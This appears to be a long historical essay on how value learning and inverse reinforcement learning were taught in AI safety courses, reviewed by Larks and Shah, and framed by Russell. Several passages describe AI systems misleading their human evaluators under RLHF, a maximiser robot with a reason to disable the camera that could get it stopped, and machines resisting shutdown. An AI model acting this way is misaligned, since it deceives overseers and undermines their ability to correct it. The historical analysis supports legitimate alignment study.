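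If the adapted list is a fair guide, someone who did only the required work in 2021 learned about assistance games as a constructive proposal and could finish the week without reading any of the main essays against value inference. The commentary called the week's techniques the "core building blocks" for solving outer alignment, the problem of giving a system a training objective that matches what people want.

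The list links to Christiano's own website for the essay on ambitious and narrow value learning, and to the research paper for Armstrong and Mindermann's result. A participant could read both without learning that Shah had included versions of them in the larger argument of his series.

### IRL as one technique among several, early 2022

The edition for January to March 2022 included IRL in its core. Ngo introduced four techniques for training AI on human data: reward modelling, IRL, cooperative IRL and behavioural cloning, which trains a system to do what people did in the same situation. He pointed out that in cooperative IRL, a person's best strategy is often to help the machine learn their goal. He wrote that each technique improved on standard reinforcement learning in some ways but had weaknesses that kept it from solving the whole alignment problem, and he did not single out IRL as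 a failure.

Participants who didn't already understand IRL had different readings from those who did, but the titles are uncertain. A good candidate for the beginners is a 2016 IRL video on the 2023 list, evidently Isbell and Littman's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Example*, which comes from an online course on reinforcement learning and would suit a beginner. The others were most likely assigned the paper on cooperative IRL by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, since Ngo discussed it in his introduction to the week and the other papers he discussed there were all core readings.

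By then, the essay on goal-directed agents was no longer required reading. The participant who noticed this had found the essay unconvincing and didn't much mind, but pointed out that all the week's required readings now assumed AGI would have large-scale goals. Before the course, this participant had assumed that an AI with an objective function must pursue it as a goal, and only Ngo's own essay on goals and agency had changed their mind. Ngo agreed that participants should consider the question. He said he was "not totally happy with any of the posts covering this", but settled on part of a report by Joe Carlsmith about whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk.

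The course designer stopped requiring the one essay from Shah's series known to have been required in 2021, because other texts seemed to cover the topic better. By late 2022, neither of Shah's two essays on goal-directedness was even listed as further reading for that week. The course kept covering the question for a while, but with other texts, which counts against the idea that the series itself had become standard.

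In both the adapted list and the early 2022 edition, the week on learning from humans comes just before a week on breaking tasks into parts that people can supervise. Ngo promised in early 2022 that the following week would make the techniques "more powerful and scalable". Participants therefore already went from learning from humans to scalable oversight (helping people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge unaided) before Christiano's essay gave them a reason to make that move.

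### Christiano's essay in the core, late 2022

By late 2022 Ngo had redesigned the week. Participants watched part of a lecture on behavioural cloning and read four blog posts about training and testing language models and other systems with human or AI feedback, along with the full paper behind one of the posts. IRL was no longer a core topic, and Ngo's introduction to the week did not mention it by name. The last core reading was "The easy goal inference problem is still hard".

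Ngo summarized Christiano's argument that inferring human values is probably too hard a problem for "the techniques discussed so far" to solve reliably. He wrote that this possibility motivates the extensions in later weeks. The next week covered recursive task decomposition, in which a system solves a large problem by breaking it into smaller ones, along with iterated amplification and debate between AI systems. Ngo acknowledged that these methods were less well tested than the earlier ones, but he thought there were stronger reasons why they might work on more capable systems. He regretted that no technique yet had both advantages.

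This put the essay to a new use. Christiano wrote it in 2015 about systems that infer what a person wants from her behaviour, and the form of RLHF taught in the course comes from a 2017 paper. The argument applies directly to behavioural cloning, because the complete table of a person's behaviour in his thought experiment is a perfect clone, mistakes included. Applying it to RLHF takes another step, which participants had to make on their own because the essay predates the method. A rater's judgements are also behaviour and also contain mistakes, so a system that learns to satisfy the rater will learn to satisfy her errors too. But a developer who uses RLHF to improve summaries does not claim to have found out everything the rater values.

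#### What the notes added about IRL

Readers who continued to Ngo's notes found a comparison of methods that ended with IRL. Ngo wrote that behavioural cloning gives a system the least incentive to misbehave but is the hardest method to push beyond human ability. RLHF can reward good behaviour that nobody expected, but it can also reward manipulation, and Ngo cited an agent that had learned to mislead the person evaluating it. IRL and cooperative IRL, he wrote, could work even on tasks that people cannot evaluate, but the theoretical case for this depends on "implausibly accurate models of human (ir)rationality".

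Ngo's sentence applies only to tasks that people cannot evaluate, a restriction that is easy to forget. He does not imply that IRL fails at ordinary tasks, and he credits it with a possible advantage over RLHF on the tasks that worried him most. Christiano had similarly limited his argument to machines meant to outperform people. But a participant who remembered only the phrase "implausibly accurate models" would think that IRL needs such models for everything.

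Armstrong's "Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever" was further reading. In his summary of it, Ngo wrote that accounting for human irrationality would be difficult, because many combinations of preferences and biases fit the same behaviour and "the simplest is not necessarily the most accurate". This is close to what Armstrong and Mindermann had proved. It is more restrained than the essay, because Ngo left out their conjecture that simplicity favours the wrong answer and the essay's conclusion that IRL must fail.

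Two other further readings suggested ways forward. One, by Owain Evans and colleagues, discussed how to allow for particular biases when learning what people want. The other, by Hong Jun Jeon and colleagues, proposed a single framework for learning rewards from many kinds of human data, and Ngo used it to explain that IRL and reward modelling are two versions of the same task. By Ngo's estimates, these two readings, Armstrong's essay and the paper on cooperative IRL would together have taken about 140 minutes. The core readings took 70 minutes, plus one full paper. Learning about IRL properly would have taken more than the two hours set aside for the whole week.

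What a newcomer learned about IRL therefore depended heavily on how much of the reading they did. Someone who did only the core reading would learn why it is hard to improve on a person's choices without knowing which ones are mistakes, and would meet this objection before seeing a worked example of the method. They would not learn what IRL had achieved or how researchers were trying to model human bias, but they would at least see Christiano's favourable view of the general approach, because his essay opens with it.

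#### The exercises

Participants chose one exercise each week. Two of the five exercises for that week dealt with inferring values, and both relied on further reading. One was for participants familiar with cooperative IRL, who had to say whether it helps with the problems Christiano describes.

The diner who prefers fruit but gives in to cake when the trolley arrives can show what a good answer might look like. If she knows that the machine is learning from her, she can order fruit the evening before to teach it what she prefers, which is better evidence than it would get by watching her eat. But if she then takes the cake anyway, a machine that treats everything she does as deliberate teaching will misread that lapse as teaching too. Cooperation gives her more ways to be understood, but the machine still needs a model of how she makes mistakes.

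The other exercise was to read Armstrong and then explain "why does reward learning ever work in practice?" It was a good question because by late 2022 participants could see RLHF working in language models, even though Armstrong's argument applies to RLHF as much as to IRL. The cake arithmetic also applies to a pair of summaries, A and B. If people comparing them choose A 80% of the time, a standard reward model scores A higher. A model that assumed people choose the summary they like less would score B higher and predict exactly the same choices.

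Developers use the first model because they assume that people tend to choose what they think is better. That assumption is safe for short summaries, since a rater can read both. If somebody got the sign wrong, the system would produce terrible summaries and people would soon notice. On this answer, reward learning works because people supply the assumption that the data cannot, and because they can recognise a bad result. As the work becomes harder to judge, the assumption becomes less safe and bad results become harder to recognise. A participant who reached this answer would have connected Armstrong's result to the following week's topic more directly than Christiano's essay does.

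A third exercise addressed the same weakness using an experiment in which Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained a language model to write summaries that people liked. They reported that optimising the learned reward "eventually leads to sample quality degradation". Ngo asked participants to explain the shape of their curves and suggest how to stop the decline. A learned reward that works under light optimisation can do harm when optimised heavily, which is the practical form of the worry about giving inferred values to a powerful maximiser.

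Elsewhere in the course, the question behind ambitious value learning had become a topic for discussion, which participants did not have to prepare for. In week 2, Ngo suggested that groups discuss whether "what the human wants" means what she says, what she thinks, or what she would think after much longer reflection. He also suggested asking how an AI could be aligned with a group of people.

It is hard to estimate how many people read Christiano's essay through the course in these years. The cohort of about 150 people came before the edition in which the essay is known to have been core reading, so it cannot be used as a count of people who were required to read it.

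### The 2023 edition and what participants wrote down

The next round, which began in February 2023, reordered the readings. It dropped the week on learning from humans and moved that week's main texts to week 2, on reward misspecification (giving a system an objective that differs from what people want) and instrumental convergence (the tendency for the same means, such as gaining resources, to serve very different goals). Weeks 4 and 5 now both had scalable oversight in their titles.

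Reynolds, who took the course in 2021 and led groups in 2022 and 2023, lists an IRL video and Christiano's essay together in week 2. He labels optional readings elsewhere but doesn't label either of these optional, and his total for the week, about 80 minutes, matches the time given in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*. Both were therefore probably core material. IRL had been absent from the core only briefly, and newcomers could again see an example of the method before reading the argument about its limits.

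Reynolds dates the essay to 2018, the year Shah reposted it. BlueDot also included an audio version in the readings for its alignment course, and the recording's page links to the Alignment Forum, where the repost is. By then, readers who followed the links were more likely to come across Shah's series than the participants of 2021 had been. The recording's description might also have given them an odd first impression of the essay. It reproduces the opening, in which Christiano lists the advantages of inferring what users want and calls it "a particularly promising angle on the AI safety problem", but stops before the argument that gives the essay its title.

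Reynolds also published a summary meant to condense about 30 hours of reading and discussion into half an hour. In the part on week 2, he presents RLHF and IRL as two ways for an AI to learn from people when nobody can write the right reward function by hand. He describes IRL in a single line, saying that the reward function is learned "purely from observations". Christiano's objection calls that "purely" into question, but Reynolds does not mention it, even though the essay is on his list. In the part on week 4, he defines scalable oversight but doesn't connect it with the difficulty of inferring values, a connection Ngo had wanted participants to make in the previous edition.

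Reynolds's summary mentions IRL but not that anybody had argued against relying on it. Some of this is due to compression, and the summary is uneven, with the discussion of week 4 labelled "ChatGPT" and the entries for weeks 5 and 6 left empty. But Reynolds had been through the material twice, first as a participant and then as a paid facilitator.

Another participant's *Artificial General Intelligence Safety Fundamentals Notes* (April 2023) begin the same week with specification gaming, where a system meets its stated objective without producing the intended outcome. In the previous week's notes, the writer works through another contrast, between people who approach AI safety as engineers and people who approach it as philosophers, and in one place guesses at what a reading meant. A third participant wished the course had included more arguments against the classic case for AI risk, and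 thought a week on adversarial techniques for scalable oversight was of little use to someone who only wanted an overview.

These records come from a few people who chose to publish, so they can't establish what the typical participant remembered. They do show that assigning an essay is weak evidence that participants absorbed its argument. If a facilitator could leave Christiano's point out of a summary of the course, anyone relying on the syllabuses alone will overestimate how widely newcomers absorbed it.

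### Human feedback takes over, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024 BlueDot Impact's alignment course opened with sessions on the prospects for AI and what AI safety is. Later sessions covered "Reinforcement learning from human (or AI) feedback", scalable oversight, interpretability, technical governance and ways to contribute. No session covered inverse reinforcement learning or inferring values. One activity in the second session was related to the older question of ambitious value learning. Participants voted on a set of statements, including that we must "solve" moral philosophy to align AI with human values. They could vote by gut feeling, and then compared their reasons in pairs.

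The unit descriptions in BlueDot Impact's later version of the course place human and AI feedback under the question "Why do AI systems today mostly do what we want?", and scalable oversight under the question of how to extend that feedback to more powerful models. The course had moved from comparing several ways to learn from people to explaining the one that companies use. A likely reason is that RLHF had become familiar. In 2021 it was one research method among several, but by 2024 participants had been using chatbots trained with it.

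Christiano's essay therefore seems to have left the course's core material between the early 2023 and March 2024 rounds. It could have remained as an optional text or recording for longer.

The *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* lists every reading, which removes much of the doubt about what came afterwards. Its compilers clearly knew the older course, since their description of one machine-learning lecture repeats Ngo's almost word for word. They included five texts that Christiano wrote or co-wrote, including his work on RLHF and a story about how alignment might fail. But they left out IRL, "The easy goal inference problem is still hard" and Armstrong's essay, even from the further readings.

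Their introduction also gave a different history, in which developers used to train AI systems on simple proxy objectives, which the systems exploited, and now train them on the approval of human evaluators. People can be deceived, so approval is also an imperfect proxy, and the concern is that training on tasks evaluators cannot judge will favour systems that deceive them more skilfully. This account omits the proposal to infer human values from behaviour, and therefore also the reasons it was set aside.

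In late 2022, participants read Christiano's essay to see why learning from people might not be enough. By spring 2025, texts about the faults of RLHF had replaced it in this role. "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" is one of that curriculum's core readings, and a survey of RLHF's open problems and limitations is further reading. These texts were more direct, because participants could look at evidence from trained models and no longer had to apply an argument about observed behaviour to a method based on ratings. But participants lost the more general point that no amount of data about a person settles which of her choices are mistakes.

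MAIA's summer 2026 curriculum at MIT takes the same approach. One week, on outer alignment, covers specification gaming, RLHF and the gap between what designers intend and what a system is trained to pursue. The stated aim of *Week 2* is for participants to explain how RLHF and reward modelling improve alignment somewhat "while still leaving important gaps". The first core readings are DeepMind's article on specification gaming and a text on training language models to follow instructions. MAIA sets no work outside the weekly meetings, which leaves less room for a difficult conceptual essay than when participants prepared for two hours.

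DeepMind's article "Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity", by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, was core reading more often than Christiano's essay. It was optional in the list adapted from the first edition, then core in early 2022, late 2022, spring 2025 and at MIT in 2026, and it also appeared on the 2023 list. Christiano's essay was definitely core in one edition over the same period and probably in a second. If "standard reading" means something that successive teachers keep assigning, the article clearly qualifies, but the essay did only briefly.

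### Copies, follow-up courses and universities

Some of the agreement between these syllabuses comes from copying. TAISI, an AI safety group in Toronto, described the readings for its autumn 2025 fellowship as almost a copy of BlueDot's alignment curriculum. After an introduction to alignment, participants studied human or AI feedback in week 3 and scalable oversight in week 4. Because of such copying, a few course designers can change the readings in many places at once, and neither TAISI's list nor the earlier one adapted from Cambridge is an independent judgement that IRL no longer belongs in an introduction.

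Ngo also designed a follow-up course, Alignment 201, for people preparing to take part in research discussions. It assumed they had completed the introductory curriculum and courses on deep learning and reinforcement learning. People at that level could have learned how IRL works elsewhere, much as the early 2022 edition had allowed for, so leaving IRL out of an introductory course matters most for people who don't study further.

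At Google DeepMind, Shah wrote the first exercise for a course on AGI safety. In *AGI safety course workbook*, he describes a simple planning program that predicts the consequences of every possible plan, scores them by some metric and carries out the plan with the highest score. The designers want a robot that plans this way to push one box into a hole, but its metric gives it a point for every box, and they have installed a security camera as a precaution. The robot has a reason to keep going after the first box, and to deal with the camera if the camera could get it stopped.

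The robot in the exercise is an explicit maximiser, which Shah's series had warned against building. The exercise starts with a bad metric and is about what follows from it, while value learning is about where a good metric could come from. This is only one exercise, but it fits a general shift in introductory teaching from how a machine might find out what people want to what a capable system does when its objective is wrong.

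University teachers of machine learning kept using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in their courses while it faded from a family of introductions for newcomers to AI safety, many of them not specialists. UMass Amherst's *CS 690S* (2026) lists IRL among its core topics, right after behavioural cloning. Its course description begins with the problem that first motivated value learning, that machine learning usually assumes an objective which is hard to specify or learn in practice. The University of Utah's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* covers human intent and preference learning, active learning (in which a system chooses what to ask), and reinforcement learning with a human in the loop. Students on such courses study preference learning as an active technical subject.

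*AI Safety 101*, an introductory text, falls between the two. It presents imitation learning, behavioural cloning and IRL as responses to reward misspecification, and examines the limitations of each. This approach is close to Ngo's even-handed treatment in early 2022.

A reader commenting on *AI Safety 101* suggested adding that feedback is generally a more powerful source of information than imitation, in the sense that it preserves strictly more of what a reward function contains. The commenter credited the proof to a 2023 paper by Joar Skalse and colleagues and said the fact had apparently been folk knowledge before then. Without it, the commenter warned, readers might not understand why alignment research had moved from imitation to feedback, as the commenter had not before learning it. This explanation differs from the one in Ngo's late 2022 notes and does not depend on how irrational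 people are.

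## Annual literature reviews and maps of the field

Annual reviews are for people who already follow a field and want to know what its researchers did that year, while course reading lists are for newcomers. A writer known as Larks produced an annual review of AI safety every year from 2016 to 2021. In *2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, Larks says the aim is to help potential donors understand the field, and compares the task to the work of GiveWell, which assesses global health charities. Larks compared each organisation's output with its budget and commented on individual papers. The comments on value learning record what a well-read donor thought of the main results soon after they appeared.

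### A donor's reading of the theorem

In the review for 2017, Larks discussed value learning mainly through assistance games, particularly the question of whether a machine unsure of what people want would let them switch it off. Some researchers hoped the machine would treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that stopping was best. Ryan Carey had replied that it might not if its initial beliefs about human values were badly wrong, for instance if it gave the truth a probability of zero. Larks agreed that a powerful AI's model of human values would very likely be partly wrong, and that a partial error would be catastrophic.

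Larks was puzzled that the machine in Carey's examples seemed to ignore an order to shut down. If people give the wrong order by accident less than 1% of the time, such an order should be very strong evidence. Bayes' rule explains the extreme case, since no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. The worry about machines with a wrong model of what people want had reached donors a year before Shah reposted Steinhardt's essay.

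Armstrong and Mindermann posted their paper in December 2017, and Larks discussed it in the next review, which covered that month and 2018. Larks called the basic point, that many sets of values fit the same behaviour, "quite trivial", but admitted to not having seen why this would be "a big problem for the IRL framework", and rated the paper excellent.

The admission is better evidence than the rating, because Larks had been reading Christiano's blog with interest and had already thought about how assistance games could go wrong. If the difficulty was new to such a reader in 2018, it can't have been common knowledge among people who followed the field.

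Larks concluded that designers would have to build some assumptions about human values into the machine. Armstrong and Mindermann had suggested assuming that people's statements are sometimes truthful. Larks pointed out that making a statement is also an action, so interpreting statements seems to raise some of the same problem. He proposed psychology and evolutionary biology as other sources of assumptions. In the same review, he welcomed work by Reddy and colleagues as a possible way around the result, because they first learned a person's mistaken beliefs from a task with a known goal.

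Larks still saw value in inverse reinforcement learning despite the theorem. Aaron Tucker and colleagues had applied the technique to an Atari game, and Larks thought this worth pursuing because the wider field would need convincing that safer methods lose little performance.

Larks was less enthusiastic about Shah's series, finding it a nice introduction to many of the issues, such as why imitating people is not enough, but seeing little new in what had come out by then. Larks gave much the same verdict on *Embedded Agency*, another of the Forum's launch series. A reviewer who ranks organisations by their new research will give little credit to exposition, which is what Shah had set out to provide in the opening part.

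A year later, Larks expected attentive readers to remember the theorem. By then, Shah and colleagues had tried to learn people's biases and values together. Larks read them as arguing that a task impossible in theory is possible in practice, provided that people are close to optimal, and compared this with the "no free lunch" theorems, which seldom cause problems for people building working systems. The paper also suggested using decisions that people are guaranteed to get right as a fixed point. Larks doubted this because people are often most irrational about what matters most to them, such as love. Larks still called the paper excellent, but admitted to not understanding why the method had worked fairly well in its simple simulated worlds.

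Larks also recommended Armstrong's new research agenda, in which Armstrong no longer relied on behaviour alone and proposed extracting partial preferences from how human minds represent the world.

By 2019 Larks was also testing other work against the theorem. Turner and colleagues had tried to stop agents doing irreversible damage by making them take account of randomly generated goals, which did not include the true one. Larks could not see how this avoided Armstrong and Mindermann's problem when the goals came from the entire space of possible goals. But the theorem doesn't apply to Turner's method, which does not infer anyone's values from behaviour.

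### Shah's summary and his full text

Shah covered the same period in his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (January 2020). He chose from perhaps 500 articles and linked to more than 300. He wrote both a summary of about 1,600 words and a full text of about 8,300.

Value learning is the third of fourteen topics in the summary, though Shah warned that the order did not reflect importance. He begins with the ambitious version, which he says "has historically been thought to be very hard". He then summarizes the case against it from the opening part of his series in just under a hundred words, including the lack of a clear way to separate values from beliefs and planning, and the danger of a wrong model of the human.

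The word "historically" makes the view sound older and more settled than the evidence supports. People had long thought human values were too complicated to write down, but Shah's specific reason, that behaviour does not divide cleanly into values and everything else, comes from essays and papers written between 2015 and 2018. Larks, who had been reviewing the field since 2016, saw the problem only after reading one of those papers.

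The summary gives about as much space to reasons for optimism. Researchers could aim for an adequate utility function instead of a perfect one. They could also build a machine that is uncertain about the utility function and learns more about it from what people do. If everything is specified correctly ("a big if", Shah notes), such a machine should become better aligned over time, without anyone having to get everything right in advance.

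The full text has more qualifications on both sides. Shah writes only that the lack of a clear criterion for separating beliefs from values "suggests" that ambitious value learning is hard, and he mentions that human priors help. Modelling human mistakes well enough to outperform people is unsolved, but there has been a little progress, and researchers might be able to assume something about the structure of those mistakes. He also cites a case in which a simpler, less realistic model of the human proved more robust than a better one, so making a model more accurate can make the results worse if the model is still wrong.

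He adds a difficulty that the summary leaves out. When a machine can observe only part of the world, there may be no reward function on its observations that leads to what people want. One way around this is to define rewards on the state of the world and aim for instrumental goals.

The remedies also look harder in the full text. People are fairly good at working out what others value, which suggests that an adequate utility function is within reach. But they do this in normal situations, and a powerful AI would probably create extreme ones, where people disagree much more. Armstrong's agenda aimed to supply a theory of values for those cases. Shah objected that it requires people to solve many hard problems explicitly, whereas machine learning has mostly advanced by applying more computing power. He also did not agree that people had to solve these problems before building powerful AI.

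Shah lists the conditions in the "big if" for machines that are uncertain about their goal. The true utility function has to be among the possibilities the machine starts with, and the rule by which it learns from behaviour has to be correct. There also has to be a true utility function that the person knows, which Shah says is not the case, though researchers were working on it. The machine is cautious only while it is uncertain, and once it has learned everything it can, it will act like any other maximiser.

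Giving up on outperforming people might not solve the problem either. Shah notes that some researchers doubted whether imitating people was safe or even achievable. Detailed models of people also bring dangers. A system that can predict human judgement might optimise for our agreement, and then we couldn't test it by checking whether it agrees with us. A bug is more likely to produce suffering in a system that has the concept of suffering. Sufficiently detailed models might themselves be conscious.

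### What Armstrong and Mindermann proved about simplicity

Larks and Shah disagree about what Armstrong and Mindermann's paper proved. Larks considered its most significant part to be the demonstration that assumptions about simplicity would not work, because the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour would "almost definitely" be degenerate. Shah wrote in the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* that "it hasn't been proven that simplicity doesn't work".

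Working out the odds shows how they could differ. By the theorem, an absurd pair is at most c bits longer than the right one, where c depends on the programming language, and a simplicity prior halves a pair's weight for every extra bit. It follows that

odds of the right pair against an absurd pair ≤ 2^c.

If c is 3 bits, the right pair can start with a lead of at most 8 to 1. With 10 bits the limit is about 1,000 to 1, and with 40 bits it is about a trillion to 1.

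These figures are upper limits, and the real odds could be anywhere below them. If the right pair is longer than the absurd ones, as Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove, the odds are less than even. The theorem alone does not rule out that the right pair is the shortest of all, perhaps by a single bit, in which case a machine that always chose the shortest explanation would choose correctly.

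Shah's sentence is therefore the more accurate report of the proof. Larks combined the proof with the conjecture, and only the words "almost definitely" indicate that part of the claim is unproven. But someone who read Shah's remark alone might overestimate how much simplicity can help. In a language where c is small, the theorem allows at most a modest lead over hypotheses that include the exact opposite of what the person wants, and odds of 8 to 1 are too low to justify giving a powerful maximiser its goal.

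### Would labelled examples avoid the problem?

A commenter on the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* questioned the premise that a machine must separate values from planning. The commenter wrote that inverse reinforcement learning needs to do this, but it was not obvious that supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict labels that people give to examples, does too. The commenter was surprised that alignment researchers paid so little attention to supervised learning when it was by far the most common way of teaching existing systems about human values.

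The commenter agreed that it would be terrible for IRL to mistake part of a person's values for a flaw in their planning. An AI that watches a mother caring for her disabled child might conclude that she wants to spread her genes but is going about it badly, and "help" by moving resources away from the child. The opposite error, treating everything people do as an expression of their values, seemed much less dangerous to the commenter. A machine that made this error would end up as something like a copy of people, mistakes included. It would not be misaligned in the usual sense, though it might lose out to less faithful systems, and competing developers would be tempted to blame more and more human behaviour on bad planning to get a more effective agent.

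Shah, who evidently wrote the reply, conceded most of this. Both IRL and supervised learning can match human performance, and this is accepted, explicitly or implicitly, in all the essays that call value learning hard. Those essays are about how to do better than people, because competition will probably push developers to build systems that do. Supervised learning might achieve even that if people are better at recognising good outcomes than at bringing them about, since a system could learn to evaluate outcomes as people do and then look for better ways of reaching them.

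Labelling is something people do, so a label needs interpreting just as a purchase or a meal does. Larks made the same point about statements. But a designer who uses labels assumes that people mostly judge well, rather than that they mostly act well. That assumption works better for the diner who prefers fruit but gives in to cake, because she would probably rate the evening with fruit more highly afterwards. It helps less with outcomes she is in no position to judge.

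Another reply brought up the cost of labelling everything we care about. The first commenter expected that AI systems would need far fewer labels by the time they were generally capable, perhaps only enough to pick out human values from concepts they had already learned from unlabelled data. The commenter suggested that if this turned out to be wrong, people could try to persuade DeepMind and OpenAI to move resources from reinforcement learning to methods that learn from fewer labels.

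### Carroll's single framework

Shah treated assistance games as one proposal among many. A year earlier, Carroll (2018) had used them to describe every method in his survey, *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*. Carroll, also at Berkeley, dated the survey 11 December 2018, about a month after Shah finished reposting the essays on ambitious value learning. He already cites Shah's introduction, Christiano's essay on goal inference, Armstrong's post, and the essay by Steinhardt and Evans.

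Carroll took up Shah's argument quickly but dropped a qualification. Carroll assumes that AI systems maximise expected utility and learn from human data, and cites Shah's essay for the view that this poses an insurmountable challenge to full alignment. Shah had called the obstacles only perhaps insurmountable.

Carroll compared the methods by what information a person gives the machine, what each method assumes about that person, what the machine learns, and whether the method could work on a large scale. Inverse reward design, in the second row below, treats a hand-written reward function as a clue to what its author wanted in a particular setting. Iterated amplification has a person solve hard problems by breaking them into parts that an AI can solve, then trains the AI to imitate the whole process.

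| Method | What the person supplies | What Carroll took it to assume about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations | Acts nearly optimally, with random errors |
| Inverse reward design | A reward function for known settings | Can write a nearly optimal one for those settings |
| Learning from preferences | Comparisons between clips of behaviour | Compares nearly optimally, from clips long enough to judge |
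| Imitation learning | Demonstrations | Behaves as we would want the machine to behave |
| Iterated amplification | Ways to divide a task and combine the answers | Performs the task well when given answers to its parts |
| Debate | Verdicts on arguments between AI systems | Can tell which side is being truthful |

Carroll classifies the first three as value learning and the rest as imitation, then recasts all six as assistance games. In inverse reinforcement learning, the person behaves normally for a while and the machine then acts on what it has inferred. In learning from preferences, the machine keeps asking questions and revising its estimate of the reward. In a debate, the person asks a question, listens to the arguments and gives a verdict, and the machine uses the verdict to learn more about what the person values.

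The framework is too inclusive to show which method to use. Carroll thought most of the problems with all the methods came from their assumptions about people. He accepted Armstrong's point that no one can learn both the planner and the reward from demonstrations alone, and expected every method to rest on a somewhat wrong model of the human. The methods differ in how much depends on that model. Solving an assistance game directly demands the most, since the person must know everything relevant and plan around the machine's beliefs. The computation also quickly becomes unmanageable. Amplification and debate seemed to demand less, because they rely on people only when those people are deliberating carefully.

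Carroll also gave reasons to still want a learned reward function. Once a machine has roughly the right one, ordinary reinforcement learning can take it beyond human performance, and the reward may carry over to new situations better than copied behaviour does. But optimisation can turn a small error in the reward into a catastrophe. To reduce this risk, he suggested letting the machine ask for clarification or optimising less hard, for example with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring share of actions instead of taking the top one. He concluded that none of the methods clearly solved alignment at scale, but that some could become parts of a solution.

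Carroll's scheme casts doubt on a contrast drawn in introductory courses, which taught learning from people first and then presented scalable oversight as a different approach. If debate and amplification are also assistance games, moving to them changes what the person contributes and how much the machine has to assume about her, but it doesn't remove the need for assumptions.

### How the label shifted

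A few months after his review, Shah presented the same research in *What's been happening in AI alignment?* to an audience that knew the arguments for AI risk but not necessarily the technical work. He described value learning as the main proposed solution to the specification problem, which is how to tell an AI system what counts as good behaviour. A robot that learned to clean your room and then did so reliably would be an example of value learning. Shah thought "specification learning" might be a better name, but "value learning" had stuck.

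In the summary of his review, he had introduced the topic as building an AI that learns all of human value, and called it very hard. In the talk, the term also covered assistance games, demonstrations, human evaluation of proposed behaviour, and even trying to build a machine that is motivated to be helpful. Much of that is narrow value learning or something close to it. A reader who misses this change in meaning could think that he had become much more hopeful within months.

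Shah told his audience that the theorem showed the task to be impossible only in a "super-general case", and that finding a method for the people who actually exist is "merely very, very difficult". He gave two other reasons for caution about assistance games. They take an enormous amount of computation, and they need a good model of how preferences lead to behaviour.

Shah motivated scalable oversight differently from the late 2022 course, where Ngo used Christiano's essay on goal inference. His example was a crucial move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, made against the champion Lee Sedol and that no human player would have made. AlphaGo could find it because the rules of Go specify perfectly what counts as winning. A system that learns from our feedback has no such specification, so it won't find good actions that we would fail to recognise as good. The proposed remedy is to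 train the system to approximate what we would decide after thinking for a very long time, perhaps a thousand years. Amplification and debate are attempts to do this. In the talk, Shah presented them as ways to address a limitation of value learning, not as replacements for it.

Shah's other example concerned supervision. An AI asked to write a new novel might copy passages from five books in a library. A reader who enjoyed the result would have to search thousands of volumes to discover the copying, unless she could see how the system had produced the text. Even a perfectly rational reader could miss it for lack of information, so the difficulty does not come from human irrationality.

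Neel Nanda's December 2021 overview of the alignment landscape links to Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, as do a November 2023 "shallow review" of live research agendas and its appendices. These links show that the later writers knew the review, but not that they gave value learning the same place in the field.

Comparing the headings in these reviews and maps would not show whether interest in value learning had fallen. Carroll put learning from human comparisons, the method behind RLHF, under value learning. A review that lists RLHF separately will seem to cover less value learning even if researchers are doing just as much of it.

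### Who wrote the summaries

The reviews are good evidence of how people in the field described it to one another, but the reviewers were not independent. Shah compiled the series, edited the newsletter that summarised most of the articles in his review, wrote the review and gave the talk. In the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, he thanks Habryka of LessWrong and says that Ben Pace, who chose the essays for LessWrong's 2018 book, suggested he write the review. Larks praised Shah's newsletter in 2018, and Shah listed Larks's annual review among the useful summaries of the field.

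Shah left authors' names out of the text to limit the influence of reputation. But this also meant that readers could not tell from the prose that some of the arguments about value learning came from a series he had put together himself. He gave the year for links to work from before 2018, except where an article had been reposted in a Forum series, so Christiano's 2015 essay would appear undated among work from 2018 and 2019.

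Larks was the most detached of the three reviewers, as a donor with friends at several of the organisations but no research of their own to defend. Larks overstated what the theorem had proved. It is unclear how far any of this reached beyond the circle. Larks later recalled that the series of reviews had become a huge and somewhat painful amount of work, and that it had never been clear how many people it was helping.

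## Popular books and textbooks

General readers who first encountered value learning in a book in 2019 probably saw it presented as a proposed solution. In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell (2019) argued that AI researchers should build machines that are uncertain what people want and learn it from what people do. Russell had introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in a 1998 paper, and Shah belonged to the Berkeley research centre that Russell founded. The book came out about eight months after Shah finished his series, so it is a good first test of whether the case against ambitious value learning reached the wider public.

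### Russell's three principles

Russell objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. While machines were weak, a designer who had chosen the wrong objective could switch the machine off and try again. A much more capable machine would resist, because it could not achieve its objective once it was off. Russell offers three principles as a guide for researchers who want to replace this model:

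- The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
- The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
- Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell uses the word "preferences" very broadly. He asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing a possible future life in enough detail to experience it, and saying which life is better. Preferences in this sense cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future, so they are as broad as the utility function in Shah's definition of ambitious value learning.

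But Russell calls installing a finished set of values in a machine the mistake he is trying to avoid, since values are hard to get exactly right and an error could be catastrophic. In a 2019 episode of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* about the book, he called it "fundamentally impossible", partly because people don't fully know their own preferences. He later restated the principles in a chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he argues that technology has to respond to human values whatever they are, because people can't necessarily put them into words.

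Shah's objection to a machine that maximises a finished utility function therefore does not apply directly to Russell's proposal, but the objections to inferring values from behaviour do, because the third principle makes behaviour the ultimate evidence. Russell defends that principle by arguing that a preference which would never affect any choice, real or hypothetical, is probably meaningless. Armstrong and Mindermann could accept this, because their theorem concerns inference from choices to preferences. It shows that even a complete record of real and hypothetical choices fits many different preferences.

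### How uncertainty makes a machine defer

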